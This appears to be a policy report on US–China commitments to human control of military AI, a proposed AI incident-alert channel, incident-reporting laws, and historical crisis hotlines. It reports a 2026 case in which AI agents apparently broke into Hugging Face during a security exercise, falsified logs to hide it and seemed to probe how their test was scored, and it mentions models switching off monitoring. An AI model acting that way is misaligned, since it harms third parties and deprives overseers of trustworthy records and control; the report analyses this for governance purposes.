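The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how international norms develop. People who care about an issue, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some governments to adopt a rule. If enough governments adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which others join quickly because they want to be seen as respectable members of the same group. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the rule out of habit and hardly discuss it, because it is part of their laws, training and professional standards.

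They put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states. Their example is the campaign against landmines, which about 60 governments supported by May 1997. More than 120 signed a treaty that December. They add that some states matter more than others, and call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it.

By a simple count, support for human control of military AI came close to that threshold in Seoul, where about 31% of the world's states endorsed the text, but no cascade followed and the next summit drew less support. The count is also misleading for nuclear weapons, because a country without them gives up nothing by promising to keep humans in control of them. The critical states are the nine that have nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have made the promise in the 2022 paper or in Lima. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea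 are not parties to either text.

The nuclear norm has therefore emerged but not yet spread to all the states that matter. Its early advocates included the Brookings and Tsinghua experts who discussed the idea before the Lima meeting. In the United States, the norm has begun to reach the last stage. After the 2022 review of nuclear strategy, Congress wrote into the defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human actions. Chinese officials may follow an equally strict internal rule, but they have published nothing comparable.

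The broader norm, on military decisions in general, is still at an early stage. It rests on one official's account, and American policymakers are divided. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement in the military, but Congress has passed neither. A new command could still write strict rules for its officers, and those rules would be a good place to look for any practical effect of the Shenzhen agreement.

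Finnemore and Sikkink's account does not predict that a norm will pass through every stage, and many norms never reach the tipping point. The account is useful for identifying what this commitment still lacks, namely the participation of five nuclear powers and any published Chinese rule.

### Does an unverifiable promise matter?

Sceptics can say that the two countries give up nothing by making the promise and that nobody can check whether they keep it. Both objections have some merit, but they mostly apply to different promises.

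Neither president wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep a promise to leave that decision to humans, even if the other could not check. The promise could become harder to keep if a government feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, because it might then want an automatic system to retaliate for them. The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed its high command, although it apparently left the final step to a few duty officers. The promise is useful mainly when a government has this fear, which is also when it would be most tempted to break the promise.

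Keeping the broader promise from Shenzhen would be militarily risky. Liao told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and American commanders have the same incentive. A force that waits for human approval could lose to one that does not. Each side therefore gains by breaking its word, as in the milder case of the racing example. The promise is also very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but an operator can switch a weapon from "ask first" to "fire automatically" in seconds, and neither military will let the other examine its software.

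Supporters reply that even an unverifiable promise sets a standard. They say it gives officers a rule to start from when they write doctrine, lets instructors train crews to question a machine's advice, and means later negotiators do not have to start by debating whether humans should be in charge. The American defence act is some evidence for this, but American policy already required human control before Lima, so the promise to Xi may have changed nothing.

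Non-binding rules can also influence how armed forces behave. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, published by the Nautilus Institute, a security think tank, argues that a treaty on nuclear command systems is unlikely and that governments should adopt a voluntary code instead. The paper's precedent is the Hague Code of Conduct, under which states announce missile launches in advance. The Hague Code is a reasonable model for the United States, which takes part, but a weaker one for China, which has not joined.

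An older declaration on nuclear war gives some idea of what words alone can do. It was useful when leaders wanted to negotiate but did little to restrain them when they did not. Ronald Reagan said in 1984 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. He and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the line together in 1985 and agreed two years later to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The five original nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months later. By July the Americans, British and French were accusing Moscow of "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". Trump, Xi and Putin have now repeated it again, nine months after the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired.

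The supporters' reply is therefore fairly good for the nuclear promise but weak, so far, for the Shenzhen one, because officers cannot write doctrine from a television interview. The two governments could strengthen both promises without inspecting each other's weapons. *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025), from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, proposes that nuclear powers say more about their "fail-safe" reviews, in which they check the safety, security and reliability of their own nuclear systems. Washington and Beijing could each state that its reviews cover AI in early-warning systems, which would begin to close the gap in the Lima wording.

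For conventional forces, officials from both sides could start by working through specific cases. Liao complains that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and says "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". In the example of the destroyer, each side could say what it would require of the crew. The answers would show whether Trump and Xi had agreed to the same thing, while revealing almost nothing about either navy's equipment.

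## What counts as an AI incident and how an alert would work

Rules on human control apply to commanders' decisions. They do not help when an AI system does something nobody decided, which is the kind of case the incident channel is meant to handle. Bessent said in November that the channel would carry rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Neither government has said publicly how news of an incident would get from a company's engineers to the other country's government.

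### The stages of an alert

An alert would pass through six stages and could fail at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A developer notices that its system has done something it should not have | The system hides its tracks, or the victim notices first |
| Report at home | The developer tells its own government | The law does not require a report or allows weeks for it, or the company fears the consequences |
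| Judgement | Officials decide whether the incident passes the notification threshold, the agreed level of seriousness at which they must tell the other side | The threshold is vague, and officials who fear blame or leaks decide that the incident falls below it |
| Message | One government sends the facts to the other | The message reaches an office that cannot act on it, or contains too little to be useful |
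| Checking | The receiving government compares the message with its own evidence | It dismisses an honest warning as a cover story, or believes a false one |
| Follow-up | Both sides limit the damage, correct the first report and record what happened | The sender goes quiet, or the receiver uses the report as grounds for sanctions |

The first four stages determine how often an accident leads to a warning. If each stage works 80% of the time, only 41% of accidents lead to a warning. Raising that share to 80% would require each stage to work about 95% of the time. Diplomats can improve the message by talking to each other, but detection and reporting depend on companies and domestic law.

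### Which incidents would pass the threshold

In September, Bessent proposed that the two sides report incidents that count as national security events. The proposal leaves each side to decide which incidents count, so a government could hide one by deciding that it did not threaten national security. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments published by The Straits Times whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

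Three American experts gave VOA more specific answers. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

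The three answers lead to different results in practice, though it would be unfair to hold the speakers to every word, since they were talking to a reporter, not drafting an agreement.

| Case | Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan: serious harm | Sisson: research accident or deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test and enter a foreign company's network, but do no damage | Yes | No | Yes |
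| A commercial agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network by accident and shuts it down | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Criminals use AI to empty accounts at a foreign bank | Only if the AI acted autonomously | Yes | Yes |
| A model switches off its monitoring inside a laboratory, with no effect outside | No | No | Yes |
| AI trading programs cause a market crash | No | Yes | Unclear |

A stolen model, Wu's first example, does not clearly meet any of these tests, although the thief could start using it within hours.

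Triolo's trigger is probably the most useful, because engineers can recognise unauthorised access early, often from logs alone. The extent of the harm usually becomes clear much later. Japanese regulators first rated the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 at 4 on the seven-point international scale, then at 5, and only a month later at 7. A government that waited to be sure of serious harm would often send its warning too late. Sisson's categories have another problem as a trigger, because the two governments may be calling each other to find out whether an intrusion was an accident or an attack.

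Triolo's trigger would catch too much. An agent that got past the login page of a foreign newspaper would qualify, and officials who received such reports every day would soon stop reading them. The two governments could use Triolo's test to decide whether to report an incident and Chan's to decide how quickly. Sisson told VOA that both countries' leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

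The October commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state-media account, proposes a different order. The two sides would first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour amount to severe loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what should happen to a side that does not report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

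This agenda is more complete than anything American officials have published, but starting with a classification could take a long time. The first batch of the Brookings and Tsinghua risk glossary covered fewer than half of the proposed terms, even though each team could write its own definitions. Officials might get further by grading a few public incidents and arguing about the grades. The demand for consequences is also hard to reconcile with Bessent's description of the channel as well short of a treaty. No court or agency could punish either government, so any penalty would have to come from the other government.

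### What companies must report at home

Triolo said both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major AI companies to report serious incidents. The clearest US reporting requirements so far come from two states. China has national rules that require fast reporting, but they cover cybersecurity incidents in general.

California's law, SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives four kinds:

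- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident such as an unsupervised cyberattack;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

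New York's RAISE Act, as amended by New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers the same four kinds of incident with a shorter deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. China's rules came into force on 1 November 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). The Chinese deadlines below come from answers that the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gave to reporters.

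| Rule | Who reports | First deadline | Further deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
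| China, critical infrastructure | Operators of the network | 1 hour, to the supervising department and the police | 30 more minutes to national authorities, if the incident is major |
| China, central government bodies | The body concerned | 2 hours, to its ministry's cyberspace office | 1 more hour to the national regulator, if the incident is major |
| China, everyone else | Operators of the network | 4 hours, to the provincial regulator | 1 more hour to the national regulator, if the incident is major |

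The Chinese deadlines are much shorter, but they are not fully comparable with the American ones, because China's rules mainly bind the operator of the network that was harmed, while the two American laws bind the developer whose system caused the harm. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital, the hospital would have to report it within hours. But China's incident rules would not clearly require a Chinese company to report that its agent had broken into an American hospital, because the damage would be to someone else's network in another country. Separate Chinese rules on AI services might cover that case, but the incident rules were not written with it in mind.

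The thresholds also differ widely. China grades incidents at four levels, and the deadlines apply to the top three. According to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, an incident reaches the lowest of these three, "relatively major", if it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or leaks the personal information of more than a million citizens. California's threshold for property damage is more than a thousand times higher. Chinese regulators will therefore receive many reports of small incidents, while California's office may receive almost no reports.

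The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the California law does not require companies to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It adds that nobody knows what will happen after a company files a report.

Even a prompt report might not reach anyone who talks to China. California's emergency office and attorney general are allowed to send a report to the federal government, after strongly considering trade secrets and national security, but they don't have to. New York's office has similar discretion. Bessent could easily read about an incident in a newspaper before an official report reaches him.

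Washington could fix this without a conflict with the states, because both laws let a company follow a federal reporting rule instead if the state accepts it as equally strict. A single federal duty would suit the channel much better. Until one exists, some people want the states to lead. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation with China while Washington moved slowly. California cannot commit the federal government to warn anyone, so such cooperation could at best test forms and procedures.

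The technology industry has written a standard that comes closer to Triolo's trigger than either state law. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and the security company CrowdStrike, announced the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), members must report cases where AI gains unauthorised access to other people's systems, including near misses. They must also keep evidence, such as the agents' instructions and a record of what they did. SAFE is private, so companies outside the coalition can ignore it, but a federal agency could use its definition.

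### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

Governments have built an alert system for dangerous accidents before. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow told other countries nothing for nearly three days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China both belong to it.

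If an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border, the convention requires the government concerned to notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first notice gives the accident's nature, time and exact location. Details such as the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures follow as they become available. An affected country can ask for more, and the notifying government should answer promptly.

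Much of the convention's design would suit an AI channel. An effect on another country triggers notification, and the first message is short enough to send before anyone understands the accident. The convention also sets no numerical threshold for radiation, covering releases that "could be of radiological safety significance" to another state. American and Chinese officials could likewise agree on a rough threshold now and refine it later.

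The convention fits AI less well in other respects. The biggest difference is that other countries can measure radiation from a nuclear accident. The Soviet government had to explain itself because instruments in Sweden had already detected the fallout. But detection does not always make a government admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals and probably to the Mayak nuclear complex. Russia, also a party to the convention, denied that Mayak was the source. An AI agent that breaks into a network leaves traces too, but they are easier to fake and are weaker evidence of where it came from.

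A reactor leak is also hard to mistake for an attack. The Swedes wanted to know where the radiation came from and how much more to expect, but they didn't have to ask whether Moscow had released it on purpose. A government alerted to an AI intrusion would have to judge whether the sender was being honest, and the convention provides no way to do that.

A nuclear reactor has a fixed location and a known owner, but an AI agent can run on rented servers in a third country. Anyone can also download some Chinese and American models and use them without the developer knowing. If a Brazilian customer's copy of a Chinese model broke into an American bank's computer systems, it is unclear whether Beijing would be obliged to warn Washington, or would even know about the break-in.

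The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments may report voluntarily. An AI channel with the same exemption for weapons would be easier to negotiate, but it would leave out the systems most likely to frighten the other side.

### If the agents had entered a Chinese network

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a fairly realistic test of all this. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their security exercise was scored. The dates matter more for an alert system. OpenAI's technical report, also from August, puts the break-in at 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

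Now suppose the agents had entered the network of a Chinese provincial power company, which noticed them on 13 July.

| Date | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents enter the network and falsify logs to hide their activity |
| 13 July | The power company notices and has one hour to report; if the incident is major, national authorities know within 90 minutes |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents were probably responsible |
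| 23 July | New York's 72 hours would run out, if its law were already in force |
| 4 August | California's 15 days would run out |

Chinese officials would have spent a week looking at an intrusion from American servers before anyone in the United States could explain it. California's reporting deadline would have fallen more than three weeks after the discovery in China, and OpenAI might not have had to report at all. If nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the episode could only count as an incident involving deception. The agents tried to hide what they had done, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were not deceiving OpenAI, or that the episode did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

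So a channel that carries only warnings would have failed in the week it was most needed, and it would have to carry questions too. If Chinese officials had asked on 13 July whether an American company had lost control of its agents, American officials could have asked every large developer to check, and OpenAI might have found the answer days earlier. New York's law will make such checks easier. It requires each large developer to name a main contact, who must handle inquiries from the state and other government bodies, and two deputies.

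Asking has drawbacks. If the intruder were an American intelligence agency after all, asking would reveal that the Chinese had noticed it, and security services often prefer to watch an intruder quietly. American officials could also give an honest but wrong answer, since whoever runs the channel may not know about their own government's secret operations. A government would probably ask only when the danger was great, such as when the intruder was in a power grid.

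The explanation on 20 July could be quite short. California's form for companies has four parts: the date, the reason the event qualifies as an incident, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, as OpenAI was. A message to Beijing would also need to list the servers involved and confirm that the agents had stopped. Chinese engineers could check the servers against their own records, although the falsified logs would make this harder. If METR is right about the agents' aim, Chinese investigators would also have to accept that the agents had broken into a power company while trying to work out how their test was scored.

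### When to believe a warning

A short calculation helps show how far such an explanation should change minds. Suppose China finds an intrusion from American servers. It was either an attack that Washington ordered or an accident, a word that here covers anything Washington did not order. Call the chance of an accident before any message arrives *p*. Let *a* be the chance that Washington sends a warning if it was an accident, and *b* the chance that it sends a false warning if it was an attack. Then

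P(accident given a warning) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Nobody knows the real values, so this example uses *p* = 0.5, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3 for illustration. Out of 100 intrusions, 50 are accidents, and Washington sends a warning for 40 of them. The other 50 are attacks, and Washington sends a false warning for 15 of them. China therefore receives 55 warnings, of which 40 are true, so a warning has about a 73% chance of being true.

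In the other 45 cases China hears nothing. Ten of these are accidents and 35 are attacks, so the chance of an accident after silence is 0.22. Without a channel, the chance would stay at 0.5. A working channel therefore makes silence more alarming, and this effect grows as the channel improves. If Washington warned after 95% of accidents, the chance of an accident after silence would fall to about 0.07.

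The value of a warning depends heavily on how often attackers lie:

| Chance that an attacker sends a false warning (*b*) | Chance of an accident after a warning | Chance of an accident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row attackers send warnings as often as honest governments do, so a warning carries no information.

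Prior suspicion matters just as much. The Straits Times reported that Bessent says Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. If American officials who share his view put the chance that a Chinese intrusion is an accident at 0.2, a warning from Beijing raises it to 0.4, so they would take the warning seriously but still think an attack more likely.

The formula also leaves out time, which changes the result substantially. An attacker knows about an attack from the start, while an honest government has to wait for a company to notice the accident. OpenAI took at least a week. Suppose that on the first day an honest government could warn about only 5% of accidents, while an attacker would send a prepared excuse 30% of the time. A warning that day should *lower* the probability that the incident was an accident from 0.5 to 0.14, and silence should raise it slightly, to 0.58.

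Officials should be suspicious of a detailed explanation that arrives within hours, unless they know that the sender's companies can detect such accidents quickly. They should worry about silence only after an honest developer would have had time to notice the accident. This is a practical reason for each side to describe its domestic reporting rules to the other, since a Chinese official who knows how slowly American reports travel is less likely to panic if there is still no word on the second day.

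### Making false warnings costly

The receiving government cannot do much about the other side's honesty, but it can make a liar give up more. Political scientists call a message a costly signal if a liar would have to give up something valuable to send it. An attacker who wants to stay in the power company's network loses nothing by saying "this was an accident." But if the attacker lists every server and account the intruders used, the victim can use the list to throw them out.

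The receiver could also ask the sender to preserve the agents' records, as SAFE requires of its members, and to let the company's engineers answer questions. A public admission by the company would be even more convincing, because it would expose the company to lawsuits and official investigations. None of this is proof, since an attacker who has already copied the files it wanted loses little by giving away the servers, and a government with enough time can forge records.

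Demanding so much evidence would also deter honest governments, which have their own secrets to protect. Suppose the demands reduced false warnings from 30% to 5% but also reduced honest ones from 80% to 50%. With *p* back at 0.5, the chance that a warning followed a real accident would rise from 0.73 to 0.91, but China would be warned of only 50% of accidents rather than 80%. The two governments could avoid losing some of these honest warnings by asking for little in the first message and leaving the evidence for the following days. The receiver would treat the first message as a reason to delay retaliation, and would wait for the evidence before accepting the explanation.

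### After the first message

Officials who send a first message quickly will often get something wrong, so they need a way to correct it without looking dishonest. California and New York both let developers amend their reports, and a bilateral form could let officials do the same.

Companies also have to believe that reporting will not make things worse for them. China's rules set heavier punishment for operators who cause serious harm by reporting late, falsely or not at all, and allow regulators to be lenient with those who took reasonable precautions and reported on time. The two governments could make an equivalent promise not to use a prompt report as grounds for sanctions or export controls. That would be difficult to keep, especially for the US Treasury, which has already imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups.

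Yuyuan Tantian also argues that without incident reports there is no record of cases from which to see how the risks are changing. The United States will soon have part of such a record. California's emergency office must produce a yearly summary of incidents, with names removed, starting in 2027, and New York's must do so starting in 2028. Beijing could offer a similar summary drawn from its own reports. Experts told VOA that even a first exchange about recent incidents would show that both governments were serious about the channel.

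Reports of minor incidents would also let each side check whether the other tells the truth. When an American warning about a harmless intrusion matches what Chinese engineers find in their own logs, Chinese officials have some reason to lower their estimate of *b* and will be more likely to believe a later warning about a power grid. This supports a low threshold for routine reports, which staff could exchange every month, and a much higher one for urgent calls. An attacker could still report honestly for years and then lie when it mattered, so officials should still require evidence, though a good record should make them more willing to wait for it.

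## Who would answer, and how earlier hotlines performed

Even an honest, prompt warning helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. American officials have tried several times to reach Beijing during a crisis and received no answer, usually although the line was working.

*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported that Bessent, the day after he met He Lifeng in September, called the AI incident channel an "incident line" and said the two sides would discuss protocols next. Eight weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

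### What a crisis contact consists of

A contact should belong to a named office, because a link between two individuals disappears when one of them changes jobs. The office's staff should at least be able to confirm that a message has arrived and put questions to companies in their own country without asking a minister first.

Someone has to staff the line at night, because nine-to-five offices in Washington and Beijing are never open at the same time. Beijing is 12 hours ahead in summer and 13 in winter. Filling one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave. A desk with a duty officer, an engineer and an interpreter would therefore need about 15 people in each capital.

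The interpreters should work for the receiving side. On the Washington–Moscow link, each government writes in its own language and the other translates, so neither has to rely on the sender's translation. American and Chinese staff would also need agreed translations of terms such as "loss of control". The Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries are a start.

The receiver must also be able to verify that a message comes from the other government, which is called authentication. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* lists cyberattacks and deepfakes (convincing imitations of a person's voice or face) among the threats to crisis lines. A familiar voice is now weak evidence of who is calling, so the two sides would need secret codes exchanged in person.

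Text is usually better than speech for a first message. It leaves an exact record, can include a list of servers, and gives the receiver time to think before replying. Leaders may still want to talk later, so a complete crisis contact also includes a secure voice line.

Finally, staff have to test the link. A fault can begin at any moment, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the time between tests. That is 30 minutes with hourly tests and about two weeks with monthly ones.

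The two countries already have several lines, but *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, finds gaps in their speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. In one of its examples, criminals steal an advanced model's weights and spread them across the world's networks. American officials would need to reach Chinese counterparts who understood the problem at once, and a general or diplomat on an existing line might not.

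### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. The link was a pair of teleprinters that carried only text, not the red telephone shown in films. Each country encrypted its messages with tapes of random characters and delivered copies of the tapes through its embassy, so neither had to reveal its more sensitive codes to the other. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

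The Washington–Moscow hotline was first put to serious use on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent a message to President Lyndon Johnson that morning. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Johnson's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, later recalled that he had to order his staff to connect it to the White House. Almost four years of hourly tests had confirmed that the machines worked, but no one had checked whether a message could reach the president.

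The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. The messages most relevant to AI concerned the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked on 8 June. Johnson was about to send carrier aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet or Egyptian officers could have taken them for the start of an American intervention. He told Kosygin what the aircraft were for and asked him to pass this on. Kosygin replied within about an hour and a half that he had told Egypt's president.

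An AI alert would serve the same purpose, but Johnson knew what his aircraft were doing and could warn Kosygin as they set out. After an AI accident, the government concerned may not know anything for days.

The link was less obviously useful on 10 June, when Kosygin threatened military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Johnson replied calmly but moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Israel accepted a ceasefire that day. Historians cannot easily tell how much the messages contributed, because both leaders wanted to stay out of the war and Washington was pressing Israel to stop anyway.

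In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which started work the next year. Their staff exchange standard notices at any hour, for example about missile launches and arms inspections. The staff do not negotiate, and leaders do not use the centers to talk to each other. Under New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation.

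The centres are a good model for routine AI reports. In 2013 the two governments extended them to cyber incidents, so that one side could ask about an intrusion that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived but did not settle the dispute, and Moscow continued to deny any involvement.

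### American calls to Beijing

In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. The two governments had created a hotline between their presidents in 1997. Christian Ruhl, a catastrophic-risk researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, writes in *christian.r's Quick takes* (2023) that Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated American attempts to contact them. China released the crew after the American ambassador wrote that his country was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Chinese media presented the letter as an apology, but American officials denied that it was one.

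The two defence ministries opened their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Officials normally use it for secure calls arranged in advance rather than as a hotline. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotlines, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

A summit in September 2015, at which Obama and Xi each promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, led to a cyber hotline. The line was for cases where one country's request for help with a cybercrime investigation had stalled. Officials planned a test in 2016, and the first Trump administration agreed in 2017 to keep the line going, but the cyber talks behind it then lapsed. There is no known public record of anyone using it in a crisis. This is a discouraging precedent for the AI channel, which two presidents also announced at a summit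 as part of a wider dialogue.

Chinese officers sometimes answer. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, saw intelligence that Beijing feared an American attack. He called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming, and Li took the call. The two militaries had held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communications that same week. South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* reports that the meeting took place amid unfounded rumours that Trump planned to attack islands in the South China Sea. Li had good reason to want the call, since Milley was offering reassurance about an attack China feared.

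Foreign Policy's *Pentagon Hopes for More China Hotlines* (2022) reported that by June 2022 the Pentagon was seeking better contacts between defence ministers, between the most senior officers, and between regional commanders. Two months later, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China cancelled several sets of military talks in protest. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing also suspended the hotline. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of cancelled exchanges included only meetings, but Chinese commanders also did not answer American calls that week.

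On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin at once asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its Defense Ministry said that the United States, by using force, had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A paper on crisis communications by the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) cites this refusal and adds that China often uses third parties to carry messages, as it did before the two countries had formal contacts in the early 1970s.

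### Broken lines and refused calls

Engineers can prevent some of these failures. In others, the equipment worked and people chose not to use it, or were not allowed to.

| What went wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The link broke | Workmen in Denmark and a farmer in Finland accidentally cut the Washington–Moscow cable | A second route and frequent tests |
| The message reached the wrong building | The Pentagon had to connect the line to the White House in 1967 | Exercises that include the leaders' own staff |
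| Nobody on duty could reply | American calls rang in an empty room | Night staff with replies approved in advance |
| Leaders refused to talk | China declined Austin's call in 2023 | Lower-level contacts that continue during a quarrel |

The last two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a room may be empty when a ministry has too few staff or when it does not want to staff it. In Semafor's *US and China defense chiefs discuss fraught issues in rare meeting* (2024), a senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute gives an explanation that lies between the two, which is that everything the People's Liberation Army (PLA) says, at any level, needs approval from Beijing. A Chinese officer may therefore have nothing he is allowed to say when the phone rings, and not answering is safer for his career. An AI desk that worked under the same rule would have the same problem.

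In the US–China cases, silence and refusal did far more damage than broken equipment, so installing another secure line would not be enough. But equipment could matter more in an AI incident than it did in 2001 or 2023, because a runaway system might disrupt the networks officials use to discuss it. Ruhl warned in a 2024 article, excerpted in *New article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the current US–China lines were not designed to survive an attack or the wider effects of a major war. The AI channel should at least have a backup that does not use the public internet.

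*Call me, maybe?*, Founders Pledge's summary of Ruhl's longer 2023 study of hotlines, says the theory is clear, since a quick message can help leaders defuse a crisis or end a war. But it finds little empirical evidence and rates the effectiveness of hotlines as highly uncertain. Better evidence will be hard to get because serious crises are rare, nobody can rerun one without the hotline, and governments that agree to install a line may already be the least likely to fight.

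The case for the AI channel therefore depends mainly on its low cost. Suppose that 15 staff in each capital cost $10 million a year in total, and that one accident a decade would otherwise set off retaliation costing $10 billion. The channel would pay for itself if it prevented such retaliation 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the channel could fail often and still be worth having, provided it does not make leaders careless.

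### The military channels in late 2026

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to reopen military contacts between the United States and China, but progress was still slow in mid-2024, according to Ruhl in *New article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The two countries' defence ministers met in person that May for the first time in 18 months.

CBS News reported that the two governments agreed at the September 2026 summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. They do not seem to have signed it as of the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times article on that meeting mentions an action plan for relations and promises on AI and drugs, but no military memorandum.

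The delay seems to be on the American side. Kommersant's *SCMP*, relaying a South China Morning Post report from 16 November, says that China proposed the memorandum and is keen to have it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about its scope. This is one newspaper's reporting from unnamed sources, but it reverses the usual account, in which Americans ask for a hotline and Beijing holds back.

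The working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese Defence Ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, although UA.News calls it the first. The ministry's count fits the group's 2020 start and works out at roughly one meeting every two years. A Pentagon director for China led the American side, and the Chinese delegate was a senior colonel. They discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

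From 18 to 20 November, the two militaries also held their annual maritime safety talks in Shanghai. According to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026), they reviewed how well ships and aircraft had followed agreed rules for encounters, and set topics for 2027. The talks are held under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The agreement helps prevent collisions, but experts cited by Kommersant consider such arrangements inadequate for larger crises, including nuclear ones or a confrontation over Taiwan.

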